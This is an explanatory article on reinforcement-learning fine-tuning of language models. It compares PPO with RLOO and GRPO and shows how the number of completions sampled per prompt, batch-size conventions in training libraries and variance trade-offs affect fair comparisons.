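# Comparing PPO with RLOO and GRPO when they draw different numbers of samples per prompt

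## How do PPO, RLOO and GRPO use the completions they draw from a prompt?

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) are algorithms for fine-tuning a language model by reinforcement learning. In all three, the model writes answers, a reward function scores them, and an update makes higher-scoring answers more likely. They differ mainly in what they compare each score with. PPO trains a second network to predict the score and compares the actual score with the prediction. RLOO and GRPO have no second network, so they sample several answers to the same prompt and compare their scores with one another.

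An RLOO or GRPO run often generates several times as much text per prompt as the PPO run it is compared with. When it performs better, either the algorithm or the extra text could be the reason.

### From a reward to a gradient

Training starts from a prompt x, such as a forum post to summarise or a maths problem. The language model, which acts as the policy π, samples a completion y one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The finished completion earns a reward R, a single number. R may come from a reward model, a network that has learned from human comparisons which answers people prefer, or from a program that checks the final answer and returns 1 or 0. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2025) describes this in standard reinforcement learning terms, where the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and every token before the last earns zero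 reward. Many implementations also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, but the arithmetic below leaves it out.

The goal is a higher expected reward. Nobody can differentiate the reward of a piece of text with respect to the model's parameters, but the probability of the text is easy to differentiate, and that turns out to be enough. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the result from the identity ∇π = π ∇log π:

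∇E[R] = E[ R · ∇log π(y | x) ]

The gradient ∇log π(y | x) is the direction in parameter space that makes completion y more likely. REINFORCE, the simplest form of policy gradient, samples a completion, multiplies this gradient by the reward, and takes a step in the resulting direction. Williams published the algorithm in 1992.

Multiplying a single completion's reward by its ∇log π gives a gradient estimate that is correct on average but very noisy. Suppose a prompt has only two possible completions, each with probability one half, and a single parameter shifts probability towards the first. Then ∇log π is +0.5 for the first completion and −0.5 for the second. If the rewards are 11 and 10, sampling the first completion gives an estimate of 5.5, and sampling the second gives −5. The average is 0.25, which is the true gradient, but each estimate is at least twenty times too large in magnitude,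 and the second, which is drawn half the time, has the wrong sign.

Subtracting 10.5 from both rewards before multiplying gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the first completion and (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25 for the second. The average is unchanged, and the noise is gone because both completions now give the same value.

The 10.5 is a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward, which the algorithm subtracts from the actual reward. Murphy (2025) proves in *Reinforcement Learning* that subtracting a baseline doesn't change the expected gradient. The baseline b adds a term equal to b times the sum of ∇π(y | x) over all completions. Probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero, and so is the added term. The proof has a condition that matters for RLOO and GRPO, which is that b may depend on the prompt but not on the completion whose reward it adjusts.

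A completion's reward minus the expected reward estimates its advantage, which is how much better it did than the policy usually does from the same prompt. Formally, the advantage of taking action a in state s is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the expected reward from s and Q(s, a) is the expected reward after taking a in s. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) note in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that weighting the gradient by the true advantage gives almost the lowest variance possible. But the true advantage is never available, because nobody knows V.

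### PPO: a critic supplies the baseline

PPO estimates V with a critic, a network that reads the prompt and the text so far and predicts the reward. The critic is usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. PPO trains the critic alongside the policy to minimize the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards the completions receive.

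Because the critic makes a prediction at every token, PPO can give each token its own advantage. It does so with generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the method of the 2015 paper. The building block is the change in predicted reward across one token, plus any reward that token earned:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

GAE then adds up this change and all later ones, with weights that shrink:

Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

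The discount γ is normally 1 for language models. The other parameter, λ, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much weight later terms get in the sum.

Suppose a three-token completion earns a reward of 1, and the critic predicts 0.6 at the prompt, 0.5 after the first token and 0.9 after the second. The changes are −0.1, +0.4 and +0.1. With λ = 0 those are the advantages, and the first token gets the blame for a dip that exists only in the critic's opinion. With λ = 1 the first token's advantage is the sum of all three, 0.4, and the intermediate predictions cancel:

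Â = R − V(s)

Here that is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Schulman and colleagues show that this special case adds noise but no bias, however inaccurate the critic is. With any smaller λ, the critic's errors can bias the gradient.

The special case is also close to what people run. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a reproduction of early OpenAI work on summarisation, uses λ = 0.95, which would give the first token in the example about 0.37 instead of 0.4. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-7B models with λ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The reward rose with λ and was highest at 1.

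The other distinctive part of PPO is clipping, which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced so that the policy could take several gradient steps on one batch of samples without moving too far. For each token, PPO computes the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that drew the samples. Once this ratio has moved past 1 ± ε (ε is often 0.2) in the direction the advantage favours, the token stops contributing to the gradient.

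### RLOO and GRPO: the other completions supply it

The number of samples per prompt, k, is the number of completions that the policy draws for the same prompt in one step. The average reward of these k completions estimates the expected reward with little compute and no critic. RLOO and GRPO are both group-based estimators because they use this kind of average.

RLOO takes the average over the *other* completions:

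Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (sum of the other k − 1 rewards) / (k − 1)

Leaving the i-th completion's own reward out of its baseline satisfies the condition in the proof above. The k completions are drawn independently, so the rewards of the others carry no information about the i-th, and the gradient stays unbiased. Ahmadian and colleagues took this estimator from a 2019 paper by Kool and co-authors and applied it to training on human preferences. They point out that each completion serves both as a training example and as part of the baseline for the others.

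GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath work, uses the average over the whole group and then rescales:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

The group mean includes the completion's own reward, so it technically breaks the condition, but this has little effect. Lambert shows that Rᵢ minus the group mean, multiplied by k/(k − 1), is exactly the RLOO advantage. Including the completion's own reward therefore shrinks every advantage by the same factor and doesn't change the direction of the expected gradient.

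Dividing by the standard deviation is a bigger change, because its value varies from prompt to prompt. If four of eight answers to a maths problem are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of 1. If only one of the eight is correct, it gets about 2.65. Lambert describes this as a bias towards prompts that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Lambert also notes that researchers disagree about whether to remove it, since a rare success on a hard problem may be just what the model should learn from.

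GRPO keeps PPO's clipping, but basic RLOO does not. Both GRPO and RLOO give every token in a completion the same advantage.

### One prompt, four completions

In this example, a policy answers a maths problem four times and gets rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, while PPO's critic predicts 0.6 for the prompt. The PPO column uses λ = 1 and gives the advantage at the first token. Later tokens would use the critic's prediction at that point instead of 0.6.

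| Completion | Reward | PPO (critic predicts 0.6) | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 − 0.6 = +0.4 | 1 − 1/3 = +0.67 | (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 | 0 − 2/3 = −0.67 | (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 | 0 − 2/3 = −0.67 | (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 − 0.6 = +0.4 | 1 − 1/3 = +0.67 | (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 |

For completion 1, the other three rewards are 0, 0 and 1, so its RLOO baseline is 1/3. For completion 2, they are 1, 0 and 1, so its baseline is 2/3. The GRPO figures use a standard deviation computed by dividing the sum of squared deviations by four; code that divides by three would give ±0.87.

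All three methods encourage the same completions, but their advantages differ in size. Part of this difference matters little, because a larger learning rate would make up for uniformly smaller advantages. However, changing the learning rate can't correct the imbalance in the PPO column. The RLOO and GRPO advantages sum to zero, as they must for any group, while PPO's sum to −0.4 because the critic predicted a success rate of 0.6 and the sample's rate was 0.5. The critic's prediction may be too high, or the true rate may be 0.6 and this group was unlucky, but four samples are far too few to tell which.

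The same difference is sharper when every completion in a group gets the same reward. If all four answers had been correct, each reward would have equaled the average of the other three, so RLOO would have assigned zero to all of them. GRPO's numerators would also have been zero, so the prompt would have contributed nothing under either method. PPO would still have given each completion +0.4.

### Where the single sample came from

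Without completions 2, 3 and 4, PPO's advantage for completion 1 in the example would still be 0.4, because PPO doesn't use the other completions to calculate it. RLOO would have no other completions to average over and would divide by zero. GRPO would subtract the mean reward of 1 from completion 1's reward of 1, then divide by a standard deviation of zero. RLOO and GRPO therefore need k to be at least 2. Even with k = 2, GRPO is crude because it returns +1 and −1 for any two unequal rewards, regardless of the gap between them.

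PPO can draw any number of completions per prompt, k. Single-sample PPO uses k = 1, and multi-sample PPO uses k > 1. Both take their baseline from the critic. In multi-sample PPO, the extra completions are additional training examples for the policy and the critic, but they do not serve as baselines for one another.

PPO's design gives no reason to prefer drawing one completion per prompt (k = 1). In the 2017 paper, Schulman and colleagues tested PPO on simulated robots and Atari games. In their pseudocode, N parallel actors each run the policy for T timesteps, and there is no setting for how many runs begin from the same state. The practice of drawing one completion per prompt began with the first work on training language models from human preferences.

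Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) ran PPO for 2 million episodes in batches of 512 or 1,024. Each episode paired one prompt from the dataset with one completion, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes no grouping by prompt. Elsewhere in the project, they sampled four completions of the same prompt to show to human labellers.

The next year, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied the same approach to summaries of Reddit posts, using PPO to optimise against a reward model. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* reconstructs that run as 1 million episodes over 116,722 prompts, or about 8.6 passes through the dataset, with each pass drawing every prompt once in shuffled order. The paper calls this an "educated guess" about the original run.

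*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes a PPO training environment that presents a random customer prompt, takes one response, scores it and ends the episode. The run had 256,000 episodes over about 31,000 distinct prompts, in batches of 512, so a typical prompt came up about eight times. Those eight completions could not have formed an RLOO group because they were mostly scattered over different steps and so came from different versions of the policy. Labellers had ranked between four and nine responses to a single prompt, but that was to build the reward model.

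Later users of PPO have treated k as a setting to choose. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) lists the number of rollouts per prompt among PPO's hyperparameters. In one of its experiments, raising the number of prompts per round of sampling from 64 to 512 cut training time from 60 hours to 12 and lowered average performance from 61.7% to 61.1%. Most of the lost performance returned when rollouts per prompt and gradient accumulation were increased together, both of which enlarge the batch used for each update. Because both changed at once, the result does not isolate the effect of k, but it is an example of multi-sample PPO in ordinary use. Kazemnejad and colleagues had PPO draw eight completions for every question, the same number as the RLOO and GRPO runs they compared it with.

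Lambert observes that GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt than PPO does. If an experimenter keeps the old convention of one sample per prompt for PPO, even a modest k = 4 for GRPO means four times as many completions. With batches of 512 prompts, like InstructGPT's, GRPO generates 2,048 completions per step and PPO generates 512. Over 500 steps, the totals are 1,024,000 and 256,000.

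## What can a comparison hold equal, and what does each choice test?

The number of completions a run generates, N, is the product of three settings:

N = steps × P × k

P is the number of distinct prompts in one round of sampling, k is the number of completions per prompt, and a step is one round of sampling plus the training on it. Two runs can have the same total number of completions N, the same P and the same number of steps only if they also have the same k. Someone comparing single-sample PPO with RLOO at k = 4 can let RLOO generate four times as many completions, give it a quarter as many prompts per step, or stop it after a quarter as many steps.

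Suppose the dataset has 30,720 prompts, about as many as InstructGPT's, and PPO runs for 600 steps, sampling one completion for each of 512 prompts per step. The table shows the main alternatives, assuming one gradient step per round of sampling.

| Run | Distinct prompts per step | k | Steps | Total completions | Passes over the data | Gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, single-sample | 512 | 1 | 600 | 307,200 | 10 | 600 |
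| RLOO, same prompts | 512 | 4 | 600 | 1,228,800 | 10 | 600 |
| RLOO, same completions, fewer prompts per step | 128 | 4 | 600 | 307,200 | 2.5 | 600 |
| RLOO, same completions, fewer steps | 512 | 4 | 150 | 307,200 | 2.5 | 150 |
| PPO, multi-sample | 128 | 4 | 600 | 307,200 | 2.5 | 600 |

The fall from 10 passes to 2.5 is less serious for RLOO than it looks, because every run with 307,200 completions gives each prompt ten of them on average. Single-sample PPO draws the ten over ten visits, each with a newer version of the policy, while RLOO draws them four at a time over two or three visits. The fall would matter more with a dataset of a million prompts, where no run would finish a single pass. PPO would then train on 307,200 different prompts and RLOO on 76,800.

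### Equal prompts

A prompt-matched comparison tests each recipe as people use it. It keeps the prompts per step and the number of steps equal, so the method with the larger k generates more samples. In the example, the comparison is between PPO at 512 × 1 and RLOO at 512 × 4.

The best argument for this design is that drawing k completions per prompt is part of RLOO, just as the critic is part of PPO. Dropping the critic saves memory, and one way to use that memory is to generate extra completions. Lambert estimates in *Lecture 4* of a course on post-training that the weights of a 7-billion-parameter critic take up about 14 GB. The design also suits people who are short of prompts. A team with only a few thousand maths problems with reliable answers may care more about how much each method improves the model in one pass through them than about how much text it generates.

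The objection is that RLOO averages its gradient over 2,048 completions and PPO over 512. Lambert says larger batches are one of the easiest ways to stabilise this kind of training, because the variance of the gradient falls in proportion to batch size, and he rates them above most hyperparameter tuning. PPO would probably have benefited from a larger batch too. A win for RLOO is therefore weak evidence that its algorithm is better, but a loss despite four times as many completions would be strong evidence that it is worse.

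### Equal completions

A generation-matched comparison fixes the total number of completions, for example at 307,200, so the method that draws more samples per prompt sees fewer prompts per step or takes fewer steps. This tests how best to use a fixed sampling budget.

How the methods compare at an equal number of completions is often the practical question, because generation is slow. A tuning guide from verl, an open-source library for reinforcement learning on language models, describes generation as the dominant part of the runtime. But counting completions leaves out the critic's computation, which a compute-matched comparison would include by equalising arithmetic operations or time on the same hardware.

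Comparing RLOO at 128 × 4 with PPO at 512 × 1 changes both the source of the baseline and the number of prompts each gradient covers. If RLOO does worse, the reason may be that its group baseline is worse than the critic or that 128 prompts are too few.

"Generation-matched" can also describe two different runs. RLOO at 512 × 4 for 150 steps generates as much as RLOO at 128 × 4 for 600 steps, but it updates the policy a quarter as often. The 150-step run could easily lose to PPO because it is undertrained, even if the 600-step run would have won. If a paper reports only that completions were equal, readers can't tell which run it used.

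### Equal everything

In a fully sample-matched comparison, both methods use the same k, the same prompts per step and the same number of steps. PPO and RLOO might both run at 128 × 4, or both at 512 × 4. Any difference then comes from what each algorithm does with its completions, so this design comes closest to testing the baseline alone.

This comparison still tests more than the baseline, because PPO clips its updates and basic RLOO doesn't. An experimenter who wants to isolate the baseline has to give both methods the same clipping, and should also set PPO's λ to 1 so that the critic acts only as a baseline.

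This design may disadvantage PPO. RLOO needs several completions per prompt to compute its baseline, but PPO doesn't, and it might do better with the same 512 completions spread over 512 prompts. If RLOO wins with 128 prompts and 4 completions each, it may have beaten a version of PPO that nobody would choose to run. The result also depends on k, so testing one value can't settle the comparison. An average over three other completions is a much rougher baseline than an average over fifteen.

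The designs can disagree even when the algorithms and the task stay the same. These win rates are invented:

| | 512 × 1 | 128 × 4 | 512 × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 60% | 56% | 64% |
| RLOO | impossible | 59% | 65% |

In a prompt-matched comparison of these runs, RLOO leads by 5 points (65 to 60), but in a generation-matched comparison it trails by 1 (59 to 60). In the fully sample-matched comparisons, it leads by 3 points at 128 × 4 and by 1 at 512 × 4.

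Explaining the disagreement requires the PPO runs at k = 4, which separate the effect of drawing more samples per prompt from the effect of changing the algorithm. PPO also rises from 60 to 64 when it gets the extra completions, so they account for 4 points of the 5-point lead. In the generation-matched comparison, PPO loses 4 points when the budget is concentrated on fewer prompts, and switching to RLOO recovers 3 of them.

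### A paper that states its budgets

*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, October 2026) makes this accounting easier than most papers do. It compares GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), which samples completions, keeps the correct ones and trains the model to imitate them. The study doesn't include PPO, but the budgeting problem is the same.

GRPO and RFT each trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 100 counting problems. GRPO ran for 300 steps with 8 prompts per step and 8 completions per prompt, for a total of 19,200 completions. RFT drew the same total from the untrained model, with 192 completions for each prompt. GRPO also averaged 192 completions per prompt, because it passed over the data 24 times and drew 8 completions per prompt each time. GRPO scored 8.4 percentage points higher than RFT on held-out problems after training on easy prompts, and 9.2 points higher after training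 on prompts of mixed difficulty.

The study's central comparison gave RFT and GRPO different sampling budgets. It used only the 73 mixed prompts, those the untrained model sometimes solved. RFT kept its 192 completions for each, a total of 14,016, while GRPO generated 19,200 and won by 10.9 points. Chaudhry discloses the mismatch and reports that the plan registered before training had specified identical budgets. He defends the comparison on the grounds that GRPO led by a similar margin when the budgets were equal. That is reasonable but indirect, since the equal-budget pairs trained on different sets of prompts. Drawing 263 completions per prompt for RFT would have removed the mismatch directly.

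Chaudhry also deliberately left the numbers of gradient steps and training tokens unequal. On the easy prompts, RFT took 6,920 gradient steps over 47.2 million training tokens, and GRPO took 300 steps over 12.4 million. Chaudhry reasons that this imbalance is part of the difference between the methods, because RFT trains on its correct answers several times, while GRPO trains on every answer once, including the wrong ones.

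### What else changes when k changes

The number of gradient steps is the easiest of these quantities to overlook. Training code often splits the completions from one round of sampling into minibatches and updates the model after each:

gradient steps per round = P × k × epochs / minibatch size

An epoch is one pass over the completions from that round. With minibatches of 512 completions and one epoch, PPO at 512 × 1 takes 600 gradient steps over the whole run, and RLOO at 512 × 4 takes 2,400. Raising RLOO's minibatch size to 2,048 gives both methods 600 steps, but each RLOO step then averages over four times as many completions as each PPO step.

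According to *Batch sizes and optimizer steps*, in the documentation for the AgileRL training library, progress with the Adam optimizer depends mainly on the number of steps and much less on the size of each gradient. Two runs on identical data can differ tenfold in how far the policy moves per update.

More steps per round also mean that later minibatches come from an outdated policy. By the fourth minibatch, the model has been updated three times since it generated the completions. Lambert notes that this can trigger PPO's clipping even within a single epoch. Basic RLOO has no clipping, so raising k without raising the minibatch size makes it train on outdated completions without that limit, a problem that single-sample PPO with one minibatch per round doesn't have.

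Default settings can have the opposite effect. In TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models, the *PPO Trainer* makes four passes over each batch by default. A March 2025 copy of the GRPO page in the *TRL documentation* describes one update per round of generation. With those settings, 600 rounds would give PPO 2,400 gradient steps and GRPO 600.

The learning rate causes a related problem, because researchers often reuse one from an earlier experiment. They might take it from a PPO run with 512 completions per step and use it for RLOO with 2,048. According to Hilton and colleagues (2021), whom Lambert cites, PPO users can't simply rescale the learning rate when the batch size changes, because clipping ties the effective step size to the batch size. It is safer to tune each method at the batch size it will use. If there isn't enough compute for that, the experimenter can tune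 only the method they expect to lose. Chaudhry did this, giving RFT 27 tuning runs and GRPO none, so poor tuning of RFT probably doesn't explain GRPO's win.

Matching the number of completions doesn't guarantee equal amounts of text, either. In Chaudhry's experiments, GRPO with a reward for correct answers trained on 23.0 million tokens over 19,200 completions, or about 1,200 tokens each. A control run with the same prompts and settings but random rewards used 9.3 million, or about 480 each. If PPO and RLOO learn to write answers of different lengths, they can also train on different numbers of tokens in a generation-matched comparison.

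A shared length limit doesn't fix this, because it has more effect on the model that gives longer answers. Chaudhry gave a score of zero to any answer that reached 4,352 tokens. On the test problems, this limit cut off 8.7% of answers from the model trained with GRPO on mixed prompts and 2.0% from its RFT counterpart.

Some GRPO completions also contribute nothing to training, because every answer in their group received the same reward. On Chaudhry's mixed prompts, the share of such groups rose from 26–29% in the first 25 steps to 61–70% in the last 25. By then, only roughly 19 to 25 of the 64 completions in each step contributed to training. The other completions still count toward the generation budget, because generating them used compute. So do the completions discarded by methods such as DAPO, a variant of GRPO that samples extra prompts and drops those whose answers are all right or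 all wrong.

### Does "batch size" count prompts or completions?

Chaudhry took most of the GRPO recipe from an earlier paper by Bauer and colleagues, which reported an effective batch size of 8 without saying 8 of what. Chaudhry used 8 prompts with 8 completions each. If Bauer and colleagues meant 8 completions, each step had a single prompt, and 300 steps would generate 2,400 completions instead of the 19,200 generated with Chaudhry's batch.

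Training libraries don't agree on the unit:

| Library and setting | What it counts | Effect of raising k from 1 to 4 and changing nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| verl, `data.train_batch_size` | Prompts | Four times as many completions per step |
| OpenRLHF, `rollout.batch_size` | Prompts | Four times as many completions per step |
| OpenRLHF, `train.batch_size` | Completions | Four times as many gradient steps per round |
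| TRL's GRPO trainer, effective batch size | Completions | A quarter as many prompts per batch |

TRL's GRPO trainer can't run with one sample per prompt (k = 1), so the realistic case in TRL is switching to it from TRL's PPO trainer, which has no setting for samples per prompt.

The verl entry comes from verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, which gives the number of responses as the batch size multiplied by the number of samples per prompt. OpenRLHF's *Common CLI Options* likewise defines the rollout batch in prompts. Its training batch is counted in samples, as shown by an example script that pairs 128 prompts and 8 samples per prompt with a training batch of 1,024. For TRL, Hugging Face reproduces DeepSeek-R1's settings with 16 completions per prompt and a training batch of 512, taken from rounds of 8,192 outputs. In Swift, a library with similar settings, GRPO's batch size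 is explicitly defined in completions.

Suppose a researcher switches from PPO to RLOO with k = 4 and keeps the batch size at 512. In verl, the RLOO run draws 512 prompts and generates 2,048 completions per step, so it is prompt-matched. Under TRL's convention, it draws 128 prompts and generates 512 completions per step, so it is generation-matched if the number of steps also stays the same. In either case, the researcher could truthfully report "batch size 512 for both methods".

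verl's own example scripts contain a larger gap. Trinity-RFT's *Align configuration with veRL*, a guide for users of a framework built on verl, reproduces one script for PPO and one for GRPO. Both set the batch size to 1,024 and run for 15 epochs. The PPO script leaves samples per prompt at the default, which verl's *Config Explanation* lists as 1, and the GRPO script sets it to 8. PPO therefore generates 1,024 completions per step and GRPO 8,192. The scripts train different models on different data, so they aren't a comparison in themselves, but anyone who uses them as templates for one will inherit the eightfold difference.

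Minibatch size is also ambiguous. verl's GRPO page describes splitting the sampled trajectories into minibatches of a given size, which suggests that the size counts completions. Trinity-RFT treats the same setting as a number of prompts and multiplies it by k. With the GRPO script's minibatch size of 256, counting prompts gives 4 gradient steps per round, whereas counting completions would give 32.

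Two runs that generate the same number of completions per step can still generate different totals if the experimenter sets their length in passes over the data. RLOO with 128 prompts and 4 completions per prompt generates as many completions per step as PPO with 512 prompts and 1 completion per prompt. But over ten passes, RLOO takes 2,400 steps and generates 1,228,800 completions, while PPO generates 307,200. Setting the length in episodes matches the runs only if both trainers define an episode the same way. In TRL's PPO trainer, an episode is one completion, while in OpenRLHF it is a full pass through the prompt set.

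## Why would extra samples from the same prompt help one method more than another?

Ahmadian and colleagues point out that raising k, the number of samples per prompt, helps RLOO because the gradient averages over more completions and the baseline becomes more accurate.

PPO benefits just as much from averaging over extra completions, but they don't directly improve its critic's predictions. If most of RLOO's gain from a larger k comes from averaging, a comparison of RLOO at k = 4 with PPO at k = 1 mostly measures the effect of sample size. A few variance formulas show how much of the gain comes from averaging.

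### What a group baseline costs

Suppose the policy's completions for a prompt earn a reward R with mean V and variance σ². The ideal baseline is V, and the advantage R − V still has variance σ². This variance comes from which completion the policy happens to sample, so no baseline that depends only on the prompt can remove it.

RLOO has to estimate V from the other k − 1 completions. The average of k − 1 independent rewards has variance σ²/(k − 1), which adds to the noise that was already there:

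variance of the RLOO advantage = σ² + σ²/(k − 1) = σ² · k/(k − 1)

With RLOO, the variance of each gradient estimate is double the ideal at k = 2, a third above it at k = 4 and 7% above it at k = 16. Averaging the prompt's k estimates divides this variance by k, which leaves σ²/(k − 1). A perfect baseline would give the same variance with k − 1 completions, so RLOO in effect uses one completion per prompt for its baseline. That is half its data at k = 2 and a sixteenth at k = 16.

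This is why raising k helps RLOO more. Going from two completions per prompt to eight cuts the noise by a factor of 4 with a perfect critic (from σ²/2 to σ²/8) and by a factor of 7 with RLOO (from σ² to σ²/7). The gap between the methods shrinks as k grows. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that GRPO-type algorithms eventually perform as well as an "oracle" whose baseline is the true V.

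In *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019) tested the leave-one-out baseline behind RLOO by training a network to find short routes through 20 cities. Some versions sampled one route per problem and took a baseline from the rest of the batch, or from the route the network produced by always choosing the likeliest next city. Others sampled several routes per problem and used them as baselines for one another, and these needed less data to reach the same performance. The network also had to encode each problem only once for all its routes. However, this baseline adds no sampling only if several routes per problem would have been drawn anyway.

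The idea is older than the 2019 paper. *Double Control Variates for Gradient Estimation* (2021) traces it to Salimans and Knowles in 2014. *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2020) credits Mnih and Rezende (2016) with using the mean of the other samples as the baseline. It also shows that if a sampler forbids duplicates, each sample depends on the others, so the baseline needs a correction to keep the gradient unbiased.

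### How accurate does the critic have to be?

A critic doesn't have to be perfect to beat a group baseline. If its prediction is off by e, the expected squared advantage is σ² + e². RLOO's advantage averages zero, so its expected square is the variance above, and the two methods break even when

e² = σ²/(k − 1)

For rewards of 1 and 0, σ² = p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the policy solves the prompt. The largest error at which the critic still matches RLOO is then:

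| k | Prompt solved 50% of the time | Prompt solved 10% or 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 16 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

At k = 2, a critic that predicts 0.5 for every prompt beats RLOO wherever the success rate is between about 15% and 85%. To beat RLOO at k = 16, the critic's estimate of the success rate has to be within 13 percentage points on medium prompts and 8 on hard or easy ones. A critic with a typical error of 20 percentage points on medium prompts would therefore win a fully sample-matched comparison at k = 4 and lose one at k = 16. The accuracy of real critics has to be measured, but a comparison at a single value of k can't show which baseline is better.

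### When the budget is fixed, repeats replace other prompts

So far we have added completions without reducing the number of prompts. In a generation-matched comparison, drawing more completions per prompt means using fewer prompts, which adds a second kind of noise. A geometry problem and an algebra problem push the model's parameters in different directions, so a gradient from a few prompts may be a poor estimate of the average over all of them.

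Let B be the variance between prompts, meaning how much the average gradient for one prompt differs from that for another. Let W be the variance within a prompt, meaning how much the gradient from one completion differs from its prompt's average. Averaging k completions of one prompt leaves variance B + W/k. For a single step, a budget of N completions covers N/k prompts, so with a perfect critic the variance of the whole gradient is

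(B + W/k) / (N/k) = (kB + W)/N

Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) prove in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* that the variance is lowest at k = 1 for any fixed baseline that depends only on the prompt. Another completion of the same prompt averages out W just as well as a completion of a new prompt would, but it does not average out B.

For RLOO, the baseline noise multiplies W by about k/(k − 1):

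(kB + W · k/(k − 1))/N

The first term grows with k and the second shrinks, so there is a best value in between, near k = 1 + √(W/B). If B = 1 and W = 9, the best k is 4:

| k | Perfect critic, variance × N | RLOO, variance × N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | impossible |
| 2 | 11 | 20 |
| 4 | 13 | 16 |
| 8 | 17 | 18.3 |
| 16 | 25 | 25.6 |

RLOO's lowest variance is 16/N, compared with 10/N for single-sample PPO with a perfect critic. Half of that gap comes from RLOO's noisier baseline and half from using a quarter as many prompts. If PPO also drew k = 4 samples per prompt, its variance would rise to 13/N, and the remaining gap would come only from the baseline.

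A prompt-matched comparison would reverse the result. If RLOO draws N completions at k = 4, single-sample PPO draws N/4 and has a gradient variance of 10/(N/4), or 40/N. RLOO's gradient would then have less than half the variance of PPO's, even though PPO's perfect critic is the best possible baseline. Giving PPO the same four completions per prompt would cut its variance from 40/N to 13/N.

The sample budget also affects how accurate the critic needs to be. On prompts solved half the time, PPO at k = 4 beats RLOO at k = 4 only if its critic's error is below 0.29. Single-sample PPO with the same total number of samples can beat RLOO at k = 4 with an error of up to about 0.41, because covering more prompts makes up for a worse baseline.

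### How large is W compared with B?

The ratio of 9 is only an example, and the size of these effects depends on the real ratio. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured it on five datasets in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*. They also derived an exact formula for RLOO, which has two different quantities where the formula above uses W twice. The two quantities were within about 10% of each other on all five datasets, so using W for both is a good approximation.

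The first column of numbers below gives their measured ratios, and the other columns apply their formula to those ratios. "Extra variance" is relative to single-sample PPO with a perfect critic and the same number of completions.

| Dataset | W/B | Best k for RLOO | Extra variance, RLOO at its best k | Extra variance, perfect critic at k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base conversion (synthetic) | 7 | 4 | 63% | 82% |
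| Decimal arithmetic (synthetic) | 28 | 6 | 37% | 24% |
| Prime factorisation (synthetic) | 41 | 7 | 28% | 15% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 291 | 18 | 11% | 2% |
| DAPO-Math-17k (maths) | 507 | 24 | 8% | 1% |

On the two real maths datasets, individual completions are so noisy that the differences between prompts hardly matter. Giving PPO eight completions per prompt would raise its variance by only 1–2% compared with drawing one completion from each of eight times as many prompts. On data like these, there is therefore little reason to worry that a fully sample-matched comparison forces PPO into a bad configuration. But RLOO with a large group also comes close to the ideal. To beat it on prompts solved half the time, single-sample PPO would need a critic error below roughly 0.15 to 0.17.

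Gong and colleagues measured these ratios at a single point in training, step 150, and computed gradients for only the last four of 28 transformer blocks, in models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They also found that the best group size at the start of training tends to be too large for later steps. B should be larger when the training set mixes maths with code and other subjects. Choi and colleagues found that the penalty for repeating prompts did grow when they mixed domains.

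When the best k is uncertain, guessing high is safer than guessing low. In the example with B = 1 and W = 9, RLOO's variance is 16/N at the best k, which is 4. It rises to 20/N with two fewer completions per prompt (k = 2), but only to 16.8/N with two more (k = 6).

### What the formulas leave out

The formulas treat the critic as making a single prediction at the prompt, which probably understates how much it reduces variance. If a solution has already gone wrong halfway through, a good critic predicts a reward near 0, and the advantages for later tokens have variance much lower than σ². RLOO's baseline can't adjust partway through a solution. However, PPO often runs with λ below 1, which can introduce bias that a variance formula doesn't capture.

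Multiplying W by k/(k − 1), or by 1 + e²/σ² for an imperfect critic, is also accurate only if the size of ∇log π is mostly unrelated to the reward. The two are related if, for instance, wrong answers are much longer than right ones, since longer completions tend to have larger gradients.

GRPO needs more care than RLOO because, with k samples per prompt, subtracting the group mean shrinks the expected gradient to (k − 1)/k of its true value, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Language Models*, judge that this shrinkage matters for groups of two but hardly at all for large groups.

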